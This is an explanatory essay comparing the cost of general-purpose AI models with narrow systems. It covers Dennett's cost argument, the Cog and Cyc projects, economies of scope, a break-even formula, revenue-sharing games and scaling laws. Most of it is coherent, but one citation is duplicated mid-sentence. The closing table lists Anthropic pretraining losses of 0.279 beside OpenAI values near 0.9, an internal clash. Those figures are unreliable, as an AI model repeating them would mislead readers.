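# The Cost of Building General-Purpose, Humanlike AI Compared with Narrow Systems

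## The question and the parts of an AI system's cost

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a single job, such as playing a board game or sorting X-ray images. Others can write letters, translate, explain a tax form and repair computer code, all while holding a conversation with the user. Companies spend very large sums on the broad kind. Whether breadth and a humanlike manner account for that spending, and how much they add, depends largely on which costs one counts. A broad system can have an enormous total cost and still be the cheapest way to get any one job done. It can also be cheap per type of job but expensive per use.

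### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and specialist models

A narrow system is an AI system that does one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaGo, from the British company DeepMind, surpassed human players at the board game Go and could do nothing else. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that can do many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each one. GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI, is an example. A specialist model is one that developers have trained or adapted for a particular field, such as reading medical scans.

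Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. They also describe how a developer can turn a general-purpose model into a specialist one by training it further on a large collection of radiological images. The radiology model looks nearly free if one counts only the further training, but as expensive as anything in the field if one includes the general model underneath it.

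The line between narrow and general systems is also less firm than the definitions suggest. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Bengio and colleagues class it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to several related problems, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. But those problems all fall within one small area of biochemistry, so AlphaFold 3 fits better with the narrow systems in a comparison of costs.

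### What "humanlike" can mean

People call AI "humanlike" in at least three senses, each with its own cost. The first is breadth of ability, meaning the system can do many of the things a person can do. The second is natural interaction, meaning a person can talk or write to the system as they would to another person and get a fitting reply. The third is a humanlike body, with arms, hands, eyes or the whole human shape.

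A system can have any of these without the others. ChatGPT has great breadth and converses fluently but has no body. A humanoid robot that only carries boxes has the body and little else. A voice assistant may sound like a person but handle only a few tasks. We can therefore infer little about the cost of one sense from evidence about the cost of another, and anyone who claims that "humanlike AI" costs too much needs to specify which sense they mean.

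### The parts of the bill

Developers start spending money long before they have a model to release. They run experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test a design, and many of these fail. They collect, clean and label data, which Bengio and colleagues describe as labour-intensive. They pay researchers, engineers and data workers throughout. The final training run then produces the released model. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text or other data. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

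After pretraining, developers adjust the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular task or field, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is adjusted according to a score. Bengio and colleagues rate this stage as moderately demanding in compute (the amount of calculation, and the hardware that supplies it) and highly demanding in labour. The development cost includes everything up to release. They estimate that the data, specialised labour and compute needed to build a leading general-purpose system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars.

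Inference, which means running the trained model to answer a request, adds to this cost with every request. It has become a more important part of the cost because newer "reasoning" models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, which takes more compute per request.

Cheap models can also depend on spending that their own cost doesn't include. In distillation, developers train a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The developers save money because somebody else has already paid for the stronger model.

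### Fixed cost and marginal cost

A fixed cost is one the developer pays once, however much people use the system. Marginal cost is the cost of one more use. Development costs are mostly fixed and inference costs are mostly marginal. Calling development a one-time cost is a simplification, because developers keep updating a model after release.

As a made-up example, suppose a general-purpose model costs $100 million to develop and can do 200 tasks people want done, while a narrow system for any one of those tasks costs $2 million.

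| | General-purpose model | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $100 million | $2 million |
| Tasks it can do | 200 | 1 |
| Fixed cost per task | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of one more use | 2 cents | 0.1 cent |

The general model's fixed cost is fifty times that of one narrow system, but a quarter as much per task when spread over 200 tasks. Each extra request costs twenty times as much. A firm that needs one task done is better off buying the narrow system. A firm that needs all 200 would pay $400 million for narrow systems or $100 million for the general model, so the general model saves it $300 million at the start. But the firm then pays 1.9 cents more per request, which uses up the saving after roughly 16 billion requests, or about 79 million per task.

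The average cost per use of a single system also depends on how much it is used. With fixed cost F, marginal cost m and n uses, the average is F/n + m. For the general model in the example, this is about $100 a request after a million requests and 3 cents after ten billion. Total cost, cost per task and cost per use can therefore rank the same two systems differently, so quoting only one of them may mislead even if the figure is accurate.

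### Dennett's argument that it would cost too much

In 1994, long before any general-purpose model existed, the philosopher Daniel Dennett predicted that conscious robots would probably always "simply cost too much to make". He made the prediction in a Kyoto lecture, *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (Dennett, 1994). The version that the Royal Society published a month later, *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (Dennett, 1994), was milder. There he wrote that they "might" cost too much, and he gave this as an example of a trivial reason for doubt.

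He began by granting that a conscious machine is possible. Human beings are conscious and are physical mechanisms, so no law of nature forbids one. He pointed out that nobody will ever assemble a gall bladder atom by atom, even though a gall bladder is only an assembly of atoms. The obstacle is the number and intricacy of the parts. A human body has trillions of them if one counts large molecules, and a single cell contains machinery that engineers could not make. If consciousness needed all of that, building one robot would take more than the whole planet's scientific and engineering resources for millennia, and he asked who would pay for it.

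Dennett later changed the example to a robotic bird, which he said would cost more than the moon landings and teach researchers little, because they could learn what they wanted to know by studying its intricate parts separately. He argued similarly in a public debate with the philosopher David Chalmers, the transcript of which appears in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). Dennett said there that a bridge across the Atlantic is possible, but nobody will build one because it would be foolish and cost too much. He also said that the world already has plenty of conscious agents, and that he wanted AI to supply "smart tools" instead of artificial colleagues.

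Dennett himself noted that the step about parts holds only if all the complexity is needed, an assumption he called "dubious on its face". Artificial heart valves work very well and are orders of magnitude simpler than natural ones. An artificial eye does not have to see as sharply as a human eye to count as an eye. If simple substitutes will do for most of the parts, the cost falls, but nobody can tell by how much without trying.

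Chalmers raised a different objection in the debate, this one to the step about need. Finance, armies and scientific research all offer strong incentives to let AI systems pursue goals on their own. Few people would profit from a bridge across the Atlantic, but if many would profit from a machine that can do a wide range of work, it may seem a reasonable investment even at a price that seems absurd for a demonstration.

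Dennett was writing about conscious robots, not about systems that are broadly capable and easy to interact with. In a 2019 debate, he accepted that a system could be very intelligent without being conscious in any interesting way. His argument applies to broadly capable, easy-to-use systems only to the extent that they would also need a vast number of parts that somebody has to design one at a time. In the same debate, he guessed that IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, was a fraction of one percent of an intelligent conscious AI, and that the rest would take many more person-centuries of work, but he offered no calculation. Chalmers remarked that Watson was basically an exercise in knowledge engineering, in which people supply a machine with organised knowledge, so an estimate based on Watson includes the cost of that method.

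### Infancy as the way out, and the robot Cog

Dennett's 1994 lecture already suggested that building a fully equipped adult robot might be too much work, and that it might be vastly easier to build an "infant" and let it grow up. He compared this to making the film *Schindler's List*. An animator could in principle draw each frame as a grid of grey dots, but it is far easier to film actors and let them supply the detail. Learning would similarly supply detail that a robot's designers would otherwise have to build in themselves.

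He was then on a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein, that was trying this with a robot named Cog. Cog had a life-size torso, a head, two arms and two camera eyes, but no legs, and was bolted to a stand. Its computer was roughly equivalent to sixty-four Macintosh II machines running in parallel, each with a megabyte of memory. The team's stated aim was to build a robot that could interact with people in real time and look after itself, and it was not trying to make the robot conscious.

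Several features of the plan were ways of saving money, though Dennett did not present them as a budget. Untrained visitors would spend hours teaching Cog, work he described as free labour. The team could copy whatever one version learned into the next as a built-in skill, so the robots would need to learn each lesson only once. The largest saving was to come from how Cog acquired knowledge. Dennett wrote that any agent that deals with people on human terms needs millions if not billions of items of knowledge about the world, which either programmers write in by hand or the machine learns.

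Many AI researchers considered Cog's body an unnecessary expense, arguing that they could learn the same lessons from simulation at a fraction of the cost. The Cog team replied that designers who never make a machine cope with the real world will overlook the hardest problems.

Cog did not settle the matter. Joanna Bryson, who was formally on the project from 1993 to 1995, wrote in *The Attentional Spotlight* that it had never come near testing Dennett's ideas as the team had hoped. Dennett had warned at the outset that the project would be "forlorn" if the available computing power fell short by even a factor of ten, so the outcome is weak evidence against learning as such. Cog did show, by accident, how little it takes for a machine to seem alive. Its eyes followed people across the room. One visitor shook its hand when the arm was only clamped to a bench, and screamed that it was alive.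 Dennett recalled in 2019 that Cog was never remotely close to being conscious, but that some MIT students were still discussing their moral obligations to it.

Pretraining loosely resembles the infancy that Dennett had in mind. The model gets its knowledge by learning, and the developer can copy the result at will, but the model has no body and learns mostly from text and images that people had already produced. For conversation, at least, the thrifty view of robotics has held up better than the Cog team expected.

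### Cyc and the price of writing knowledge in by hand

Dennett's example of the hand-written route was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. Lenat wanted to give a computer common sense, and his staff wrote it down one statement at a time in a formal logical language. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain the procedure with a sentence about a horse that someone leads into a barn while "its head" is still wet. A reader knows that the head is the horse's, so Cyc's staff would record that horses have heads and barns do not. They would then look for the most general version of each statement that still held, such as "animals have heads", and add that an animal normally has only one.

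Cyc's records are unusually good for an AI project. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reports about a person-century of work and a million hand-written statements. By 2002 the total had reached 600 person-years and $60 million, according to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002). Lenat and Marcus give 2,000 person-years over four decades, and Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives the same figure and a cost of $200 million. Both cost figures come to $100,000 per person-year, which is consistent with a project that spent nearly all its money on salaries.

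The cost per statement is much less certain. Stanford Magazine's figure of 1.5 million statements in 2002 implies about $40 each, while Liu's figure of roughly 30 million implies less than $7. The difference is probably due more to what people counted as a statement than to any gain in efficiency. The total also includes some work for customers. Lenat said in MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) that perhaps half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

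General rules saved a great deal of labour. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken on the order of a hundred million statements. The staff instead loaded the standard biological classification and wrote one rule, that two groups are separate unless one falls within the other. Lenat and Marcus credit general rules like this one with keeping the work to a few million person-hours instead of a trillion. Spending more on staff could not speed up the work much. When the company tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer.

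Cyc had a large fixed cost, almost all of it for staff, and a very small marginal cost. Lenat and Marcus report that it answers common-sense questions almost instantly on an ordinary laptop. Its $200 million cost, not adjusted for forty years of inflation, is at the low end of what Bengio and colleagues say a developer now spends on one leading general-purpose system. For that money, a developer today gets a system that converses in many languages, writes code and answers examination questions, and Cyc never came close to that breadth. However, Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and where each premise came from, which Lenat and Marcus argue language models cannot do.

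## Economic models of one general system against many narrow ones

Dennett asked who would pay for a humanlike machine. A general-purpose model usually has many paying customers in unrelated trades, and economists have a theory of when it is profitable to serve them all with one product.

### Economies of scope

Economies of scope exist when one producer can make several products more cheaply than separate producers could. For two products, the condition is C(1, 2) < C(1) + C(2), where C(1, 2) is the cost of making them together. With economies of scale, by contrast, the average cost of a single product falls as output rises. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2026) traces economies of scope to inputs that several production lines share, an explanation that goes back to John Panzar and Robert Willig in 1981. An oven that bakes bread in the morning and pizza in the evening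 is a shared input.

A pretrained model is an extreme case of a shared input, because its use in one industry doesn't reduce its availability to others. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of a language model that both plans holidays and finds errors in computer code. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) separates the costs into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for fine-tuning in each area of use, and a low cost per request. Fine-tuning is cheap partly because customers such as hospitals often already own the relevant data.

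In 2023 Korinek and Vipra argued that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, since companies that each train a large model for the same tasks are paying for the same thing several times. But by November 2024 they had counted sixteen laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4, and they noted reports that prices barely covered running costs. Each laboratory still had economies of scope, but society was paying the fixed cost many times.

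### A break-even condition

The three-part cost structure gives a test of when one general system is cheaper than a set of narrow ones. Suppose people want N tasks done, q times each. The other quantities appear below with made-up values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| G | Development cost of the general system | $500 million |
| a | Cost of adapting it to one task | $50,000 |
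| n | Development cost of one narrow system | $5 million |
| g | Cost of one use of the general system | 1 cent |
| s | Cost of one use of a narrow system | 0.1 cent |

The general system is cheaper overall when

G + N(a + gq) < N(n + sq).

Solving for N gives

N > G / [(n − a) − (g − s)q].

The bracketed term is the saving on each additional task. Adapting the general system costs $50,000, against $5 million for a narrow system, a saving of $4.95 million. But the general system costs 0.9 cents more per use, or $900,000 over 100 million uses per task, which reduces the saving to $4.05 million. Dividing $500 million by $4.05 million gives 123.5, so the general system is cheaper from 124 tasks upward. At 124 tasks it costs $630.2 million in total, against $632.4 million for the narrow systems.

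Heavier use pushes the threshold up, slowly at first and then very fast.

| Uses per task | Tasks needed for the general system to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 102 |
| 100 million | 124 |
| 300 million | 223 |
| 500 million | 1,112 |
| 550 million or more | No number is enough |

The last row also applies to a buyer choosing a system after the developer has already spent G. That spending is the same whichever system the buyer picks, so the buyer only needs to compare a + gq with n + sq. The narrow system then costs less only for a task done more than 550 million times, or about 1.5 million times a day for a year. A large email provider's spam filter would easily pass that figure, but most office tasks would not. A single firm that needs a task done a few thousand times a year falls far below it.

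Tasks differ greatly in how often people need them, so a mixture of general and narrow systems is often sensible. Suppose there are 140 tasks with a million uses each and ten with two billion uses each. The general system saves about $4.94 million on each small task, or $692 million altogether, which covers its development cost with $192 million left over. It would lose $13 million on each of the ten large tasks, so narrow systems should handle those. A long list of rarely needed tasks can therefore justify a general model even if narrow systems handle most uses.

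Halving G halves the threshold, to 62 tasks. Cutting the price of a narrow system from $5 million to $1 million raises the threshold from 124 to 10,000, because at 100 million uses the general system's higher running costs then use up nearly all the saving on development. Cheap narrow systems therefore weaken the case for a general system much more than a high G does.

Reasoning models have been raising the cost per use, g. If g doubled to 2 cents, the threshold would rise from 124 tasks to 164, and the 550 million uses would fall to about 260 million. Duplicated development has a larger effect. If sixteen developers each spent the $500 million, their general systems would need to handle 1,976 tasks between them to cost less in total than narrow ones.

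### Who pays for which improvement

The break-even condition assumes that one party pays the whole cost. In practice, one company usually builds the general model, and others pay to adapt it to fields such as medicine or law. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a generalist, who builds the model, and a domain specialist, who improves it for one field. The two first agree how to share the revenue. The generalist then pays to bring the model to some level of performance, and the specialist pays to raise it further. In one example, the generalist gets 80% of the revenue and brings performance to 21, and the specialist gets 20% and raises it to 25. If revenue equals performance, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5.

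In the simplest version of the game, each improvement costs more than the last. The generalist pays c₀ times the square of the level it reaches, and the specialist pays c₁ times the square of what it adds. The solution starts with the specialist, which moves last. If the generalist's share of revenue is δ, the specialist keeps 1 − δ of the revenue from each unit it adds. It stops after adding (1 − δ)/(2c₁), because the next unit would cost more than the specialist would earn from it. By the same reasoning, the generalist stops at δ/(2c₀). With both cost factors equal to 1 and an even split, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. A single company that owned both stages and kept all the revenue would contribute 0.5 at each stage and reach 1. The separate companies stop earlier because each pays the full cost of its own improvements but keeps only half the revenue from them.

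Giving one side all the bargaining power doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the generalist can dictate the revenue split and the specialist's cost factor is half the generalist's. The generalist then does best by taking two thirds of the revenue rather than all of it, because a specialist with nothing to gain would add nothing. If the specialist's cost factor is at least as high as the generalist's, the generalist does best by taking everything, and the specialist doesn't improve the system for its field.

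When specialists in N fields use the same general model on equal terms, the generalist's level becomes Nδ/(2c₀), while each specialist's addition doesn't change. In the example above, going from one field to ten raises the general part from 0.25 to 2.5 and leaves each specialist part at 0.25. For the investor, these are economies of scope, since a general improvement earns money in ten markets instead of one. This also explains why a developer may not build the best possible model for a particular field. An improvement that only radiologists want brings the generalist a share of one market's revenue, so the generalist will usually leave it to a radiology company, and it may not be made at all.

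Laufer and colleagues sort specialists into three groups. Contributors invest in improving the model, free-riders sell it unchanged, and abstainers do neither. A company's choice depends on whether its share of revenue would cover its costs with no further improvement, and whether a small improvement would earn more than it costs. The company contributes if both are true, free-rides if only the first is true, and abstains if neither is true. If only the second is true, it contributes when some larger investment would be profitable and otherwise abstains. In the break-even condition, N should therefore count only the tasks that some company finds worth adapting the model for, which may be far fewer than the tasks the model could do.

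*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the game, in which the general model already exists and the generalist chooses how open to make it, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public). The specialist's cost of improvement is the square of the improvement divided by the openness, so halving the openness doubles the cost of the same improvement. With an even revenue split and running costs of a tenth of revenue, the paper's formula gives a specialist improvement of 0.45 on a fully open model, 0.175 at an openness of one half and only 0.027 at one tenth.

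If the generalist opens its model, it gives up licence and subscription income and gains mainly reputation. It tends to close the model as starting performance rises, because a strong model earns well without a specialist's help. The models that would give a specialist the best start are then the hardest for it to improve. Meta gave up licence income on its openly released Llama models, and Qiu and colleagues note that outsiders built derivatives, Vicuna and Alpaca, that outperformed the original.

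In both games, a specialist that refuses the deal earns nothing by default. In reality, it might build a narrow system for n, which is the most important alternative here, and having that option could let it hold out for a larger share. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model competition among several general developers, which would also strengthen the specialist's bargaining position. Both games also treat a point of performance gained from general training as worth exactly as much to a radiologist as one gained from radiology training.

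The shape of the cost curve does a great deal of work as well. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) — *The Wealth of Agents* (2026)

 describes developers who divide a fixed budget among skills. If the squares of the skill levels must add up to a fixed total, a developer with a budget of 1 can reach level 1 in one skill or level 0.5 in each of four, for a sum of 2, so breadth pays. If the levels themselves must add up to a fixed total, breadth brings no such bonus and specialists can hold their own. The paper defends the first assumption as plausible for systems that are already capable, but its model omits fixed costs, which are the main source of economies of scope.

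### Sufficiency as a rival objective

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue that developers are pursuing the wrong target. They want "task-relevant sufficiency", meaning expert-level performance in a bounded field within strict limits on energy and cost. Their rule is to choose the model M that maximises

P(M) / (E(M) + λC(M)),

where P is performance in the field, E is the energy the model uses over its lifetime, C is its economic cost and λ sets how heavily cost counts. In place of one large generalist they propose many small specialist models and a lightweight router that splits up each request. A question about a disrupted supply chain might go to a weather model, a logistics model and a legal model, while all the others stay idle.

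Their case rests mainly on running costs. They cite an estimate that inference takes 80 to 90 percent of all AI computing, and they point out that running a popular model soon uses more energy in total than training it did. Inference spending also adds up quickly. At a billion uses a day, the illustrative general system above would cost as much to run for 50 days as it did to develop, $500 million. Their evidence on the size of the saving is weaker. A small model on a laptop uses about 3 joules to answer a short prompt, while a large reasoning model in a data centre uses an estimated 29 watt-hours to answer a long query, but they concede that the two workloads are too different for a fair ratio.

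The formula is also a poor measure of "sufficiency" because it sets no minimum standard. It ranks a model that scores 30 at a cost of 1 above a model that scores 90 at a cost of 4, even if the job needs 80. Minimising cost subject to a required level of performance would come closer to what Belova and colleagues describe. Failed attempts also use energy. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) reports that one mid-sized model, Mistral Small 24B, finished every goal but succeeded on only 76 percent, so its energy per finished goal was about a quarter lower than its energy per success. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) also requires cheap systems to work reliably under unplanned conditions.

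A deeper problem is that the rule compares costs one field at a time. At 100 million uses, the illustrative narrow system costs $5.1 million. If all of G is charged to that one field, the general system costs $501 million, and the same method makes it cost more than the narrow system in every field. If G is spread over 200 fields, the general system costs $3.55 million in each, less than the narrow system in all of them. Economies of scope raise the question of how to divide a shared cost among its users, which the formula does not address.

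Specialist systems also cost money to build. Belova and colleagues would ground each one in an explicit map of its field's concepts, which would require some of the kind of labour that made Cyc expensive, although they expect software to generate much of the training material. They cite DeepSeek-V3's $5.5 million training run as evidence that training can be cheap. DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model, so its low training cost is evidence for a lower G at least as much as for a lower n.

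*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) supports specialisation on other grounds. Some apparently general models route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and the paper treats this as a sign that uniform generality works poorly. Such a model is still one product with one development cost, however, so its internal specialisation lowers g without incurring n for each specialised part.

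### Whether generality pays for itself

The forum post *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* asks whether anything of value would be lost if separate narrow models supplied every ability that people want from a general one. It accepts that shared learning might make a general system cheaper, but objects that this assumes without proof that the general system costs less than all the narrow ones combined. The post leans towards narrow systems on present evidence, because leading general models are so expensive to train and run. This compares the cost of a general system with the cost of one narrow system, and leaves out how many narrow systems would be needed. The general system's high cost counts against it only if it is spread over too few tasks.

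The post's other objections are harder to answer. Training on one task can damage performance on another, an effect called negative transfer. The post also distinguishes breadth from generality, comparing a system with 1,000 fixed abilities to one with 100 abilities that extend to slightly unfamiliar problems. Under the break-even condition, the first system appears ten times as useful, but whether it is depends on how many future tasks its fixed abilities cover.

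The assumption of known demand can favour either side. Suppose buyers might want any of 200 tasks, and only 100 turn out to have users. If the narrow systems have to be ready in advance, they cost $1,010 million, including 100 million uses of each one that finds users. The general system costs $605 million, because its owner can wait and adapt it only where demand appears. If the narrow systems can also be built after demand appears, they cost $510 million, less than the general system. When demand is uncertain, the advantage of a general system therefore depends on how long a narrow one takes to build. The economist Timothy Bresnahan likewise stresses what the inventor knows at the time, in his writing about inventions that others later reuse. A developer who cannot foresee the later uses has to commit G without knowing N.

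Faster construction would weaken the argument further. *ForgeSystem* (2026) describes AI agents that produce specialised software on demand, which is worthwhile whenever the benefit exceeds the full cost of experiments, checking and integration. Better and cheaper general models make this true in more cases. In the terms used above, they lower n, the number with the most potential to weaken the case for using a general system directly. But a narrow system built this way depends on a general model someone else paid for, so its low price is weak evidence of what a world with only narrow systems would cost.

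Tasks are not independent either. A narrow translation system can handle contracts, manuals and letters, which the condition would count as three tasks. If each $5 million narrow system covered five tasks, its cost per task would fall to $1 million, and the threshold would again rise to 10,000 tasks. Dependence can also favour the general system, since a job that passes through several narrow systems needs someone to coordinate them, and the condition omits that cost.

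The condition also doesn't account for learning that carries over between tasks. A developer who wants a system for a language with few written texts may be unable to train one on that language alone at any price, whereas a model that has already learned related languages needs much less text. In such cases n is effectively infinite and a is small. Negative transfer instead makes the general system worse at each task as tasks are added.

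A small experiment in *Economy of Minds* (2026) bears on that second possibility. It sets up a market in which AI agents bid for steps of financial research, and adds one agent with access to all four available tools. Specialised agents kept winning auctions after this generalist joined, which the paper attributes to the generalist having to spread its limited instructions over too many requirements. The agents differed in their tools and instructions, so the result concerns how to divide work among agents and does not measure the cost of training a general model. It does count against the assumption in the break-even condition that a general system does every task as well as the narrow system it replaces.

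## Scaling experiments and the price of each gain in ability

The break-even condition treats G, the development cost of the general system, as a fixed number. In practice a developer chooses G, and a larger budget buys a better system. Researchers have measured how much better by training many models of different sizes and comparing them. These experiments come close to showing what each gain in ability costs, but the ability they measure most precisely is predicting text.

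### How researchers measure a scaling law

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers test it on text it has never seen and calculate its loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next. The loss is 0 for perfect prediction, 0.69 for a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in two, and 2.30 for one that always gives it one in ten.

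A scaling law links the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked with about 20 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and held back 660 million tokens for testing. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. For each amount of compute they found the model size that reached the lowest loss. On a chart with logarithmic axes these best results lay close to a straight line, which means that the loss L follows a power law in compute C:

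L ∝ C^(−0.05)

The internal design of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Because loss follows a regular trend as models grow, a developer can train a series of small models cheaply, extend the line, and forecast the loss of a far more expensive model before paying for it.

### Diminishing returns

To lower the loss by 10%, a developer must increase compute by a factor k such that k^(−0.05) = 0.9, which gives k = (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.2. Each further 10% reduction takes another factor of 8.2. If the compute for the first model cost $1 million, the compute for the next three would cost $8.2 million, $68 million and $556 million. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

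Small changes in the exponent noticeably change the factor. Kaplan and colleagues also derived the exponent from their other measurements and got 0.054, which lowers the factor from 8.2 to 7.0.

Their formula also has no floor, so it implies that enough compute would bring the loss as near to zero as anyone liked. Real text is partly unpredictable, and Kaplan and colleagues knew that the line had to bend somewhere. They calculated that their own equations would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP. Textbook treatments such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) now write the law as

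L = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor and A and α are fitted constants. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give an exponent of 0.178 for the part of the loss above the floor. That looks like a much better bargain, since a 10% cut in that part takes only 1.8 times the compute. But as the loss approaches the floor, a cut of a given size removes more and more of what is left. The table starts from an illustrative loss of 3.0 and a floor of 1.8, which is close to the floor in one of the fits that Pearce and Song use.

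| 10% cut in loss | Compute needed, no floor (exponent 0.05) | Compute needed, floor of 1.8 (exponent 0.178) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 to 2.70 | 8 times | 5 times |
| 2.70 to 2.43 | 8 times | 7 times |
| 2.43 to 2.19 | 8 times | 15 times |
| 2.19 to 1.97 | 8 times | 108 times |

Ability doesn't necessarily get more expensive at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor may be the more meaningful measure. If so, a tiny reduction near the floor could greatly improve what the model can do. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is for a given body of text.

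### What later work corrected

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much data. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers followed the advice for about two years.

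*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported more than 400 training runs showing that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, overturning the earlier view. The researchers then trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and saw four times as much data, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Because it was smaller, it also took much less compute per request. In terms of the break-even condition, the better training method lowered g, the cost per use, and gave the developer a more capable model for the same G.

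Pearce and Song traced most of the earlier error to Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count, which left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a very small model. When Pearce and Song also left them out of calculations based on the Chinchilla data, and considered only small models, they got an exponent close to the 2020 figure. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) adds a second cause, the length of the warm-up at the start of training. Both mistakes came from experiments on small models, which forecasters have to use to keep costs down.

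### Why breadth came with pretraining

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, without reference to any particular task. A large collection of text contains recipes, translations, legal disputes and computer programs, so a model has to learn something of each to predict all of it well. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data. Loss on this text was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell along with the loss on text like the training data. An improvement the developer had paid for once carried over to kinds of writing the model had not been trained on.

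OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A user could type three English words with their French translations, then add a fourth English word, and the model would usually continue the pattern without retraining. The cost of adapting the general system to a task, which is a in the break-even condition, could therefore fall from the price of a fine-tuning run to the cost of a few minutes spent writing examples.

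In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of this kind of progress, measured in log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next token, and its logarithm is the loss defined above. The middle column of the table converts each value into the typical probability the model gave the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

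| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |

A chatbot and a system that settles open mathematical questions differ by ten percentage points of average prediction. OpenAI did not budget separately for conversation or step-by-step reasoning. Both appeared as the loss fell, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which value. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A developer can therefore predict the loss a given budget will achieve much better than the abilities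 that will result.

The series is weaker evidence than the table suggests. OpenAI measures the loss on its own computer code, and Pachocki concedes that predicting code well is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The series also gives the model for each loss but not the compute used, so outsiders can't work out what any of the reductions cost.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study for the research group METR, fitted two straight lines to the trend in pretraining loss. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI itself. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of the measurement, according to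 the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period.

OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while their log-perplexity hardly changed. If the early part of the curve is right, most of that improvement must have come from something other than pretraining.

### Larger pretraining or more reinforcement learning

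Pachocki proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set shared limits on their progress. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, replied in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that the loss is an excellent research tool but does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

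Kaplan's evidence compares the loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one number. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete. He used Anthropic's internal version of the index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post, gives these figures.

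| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
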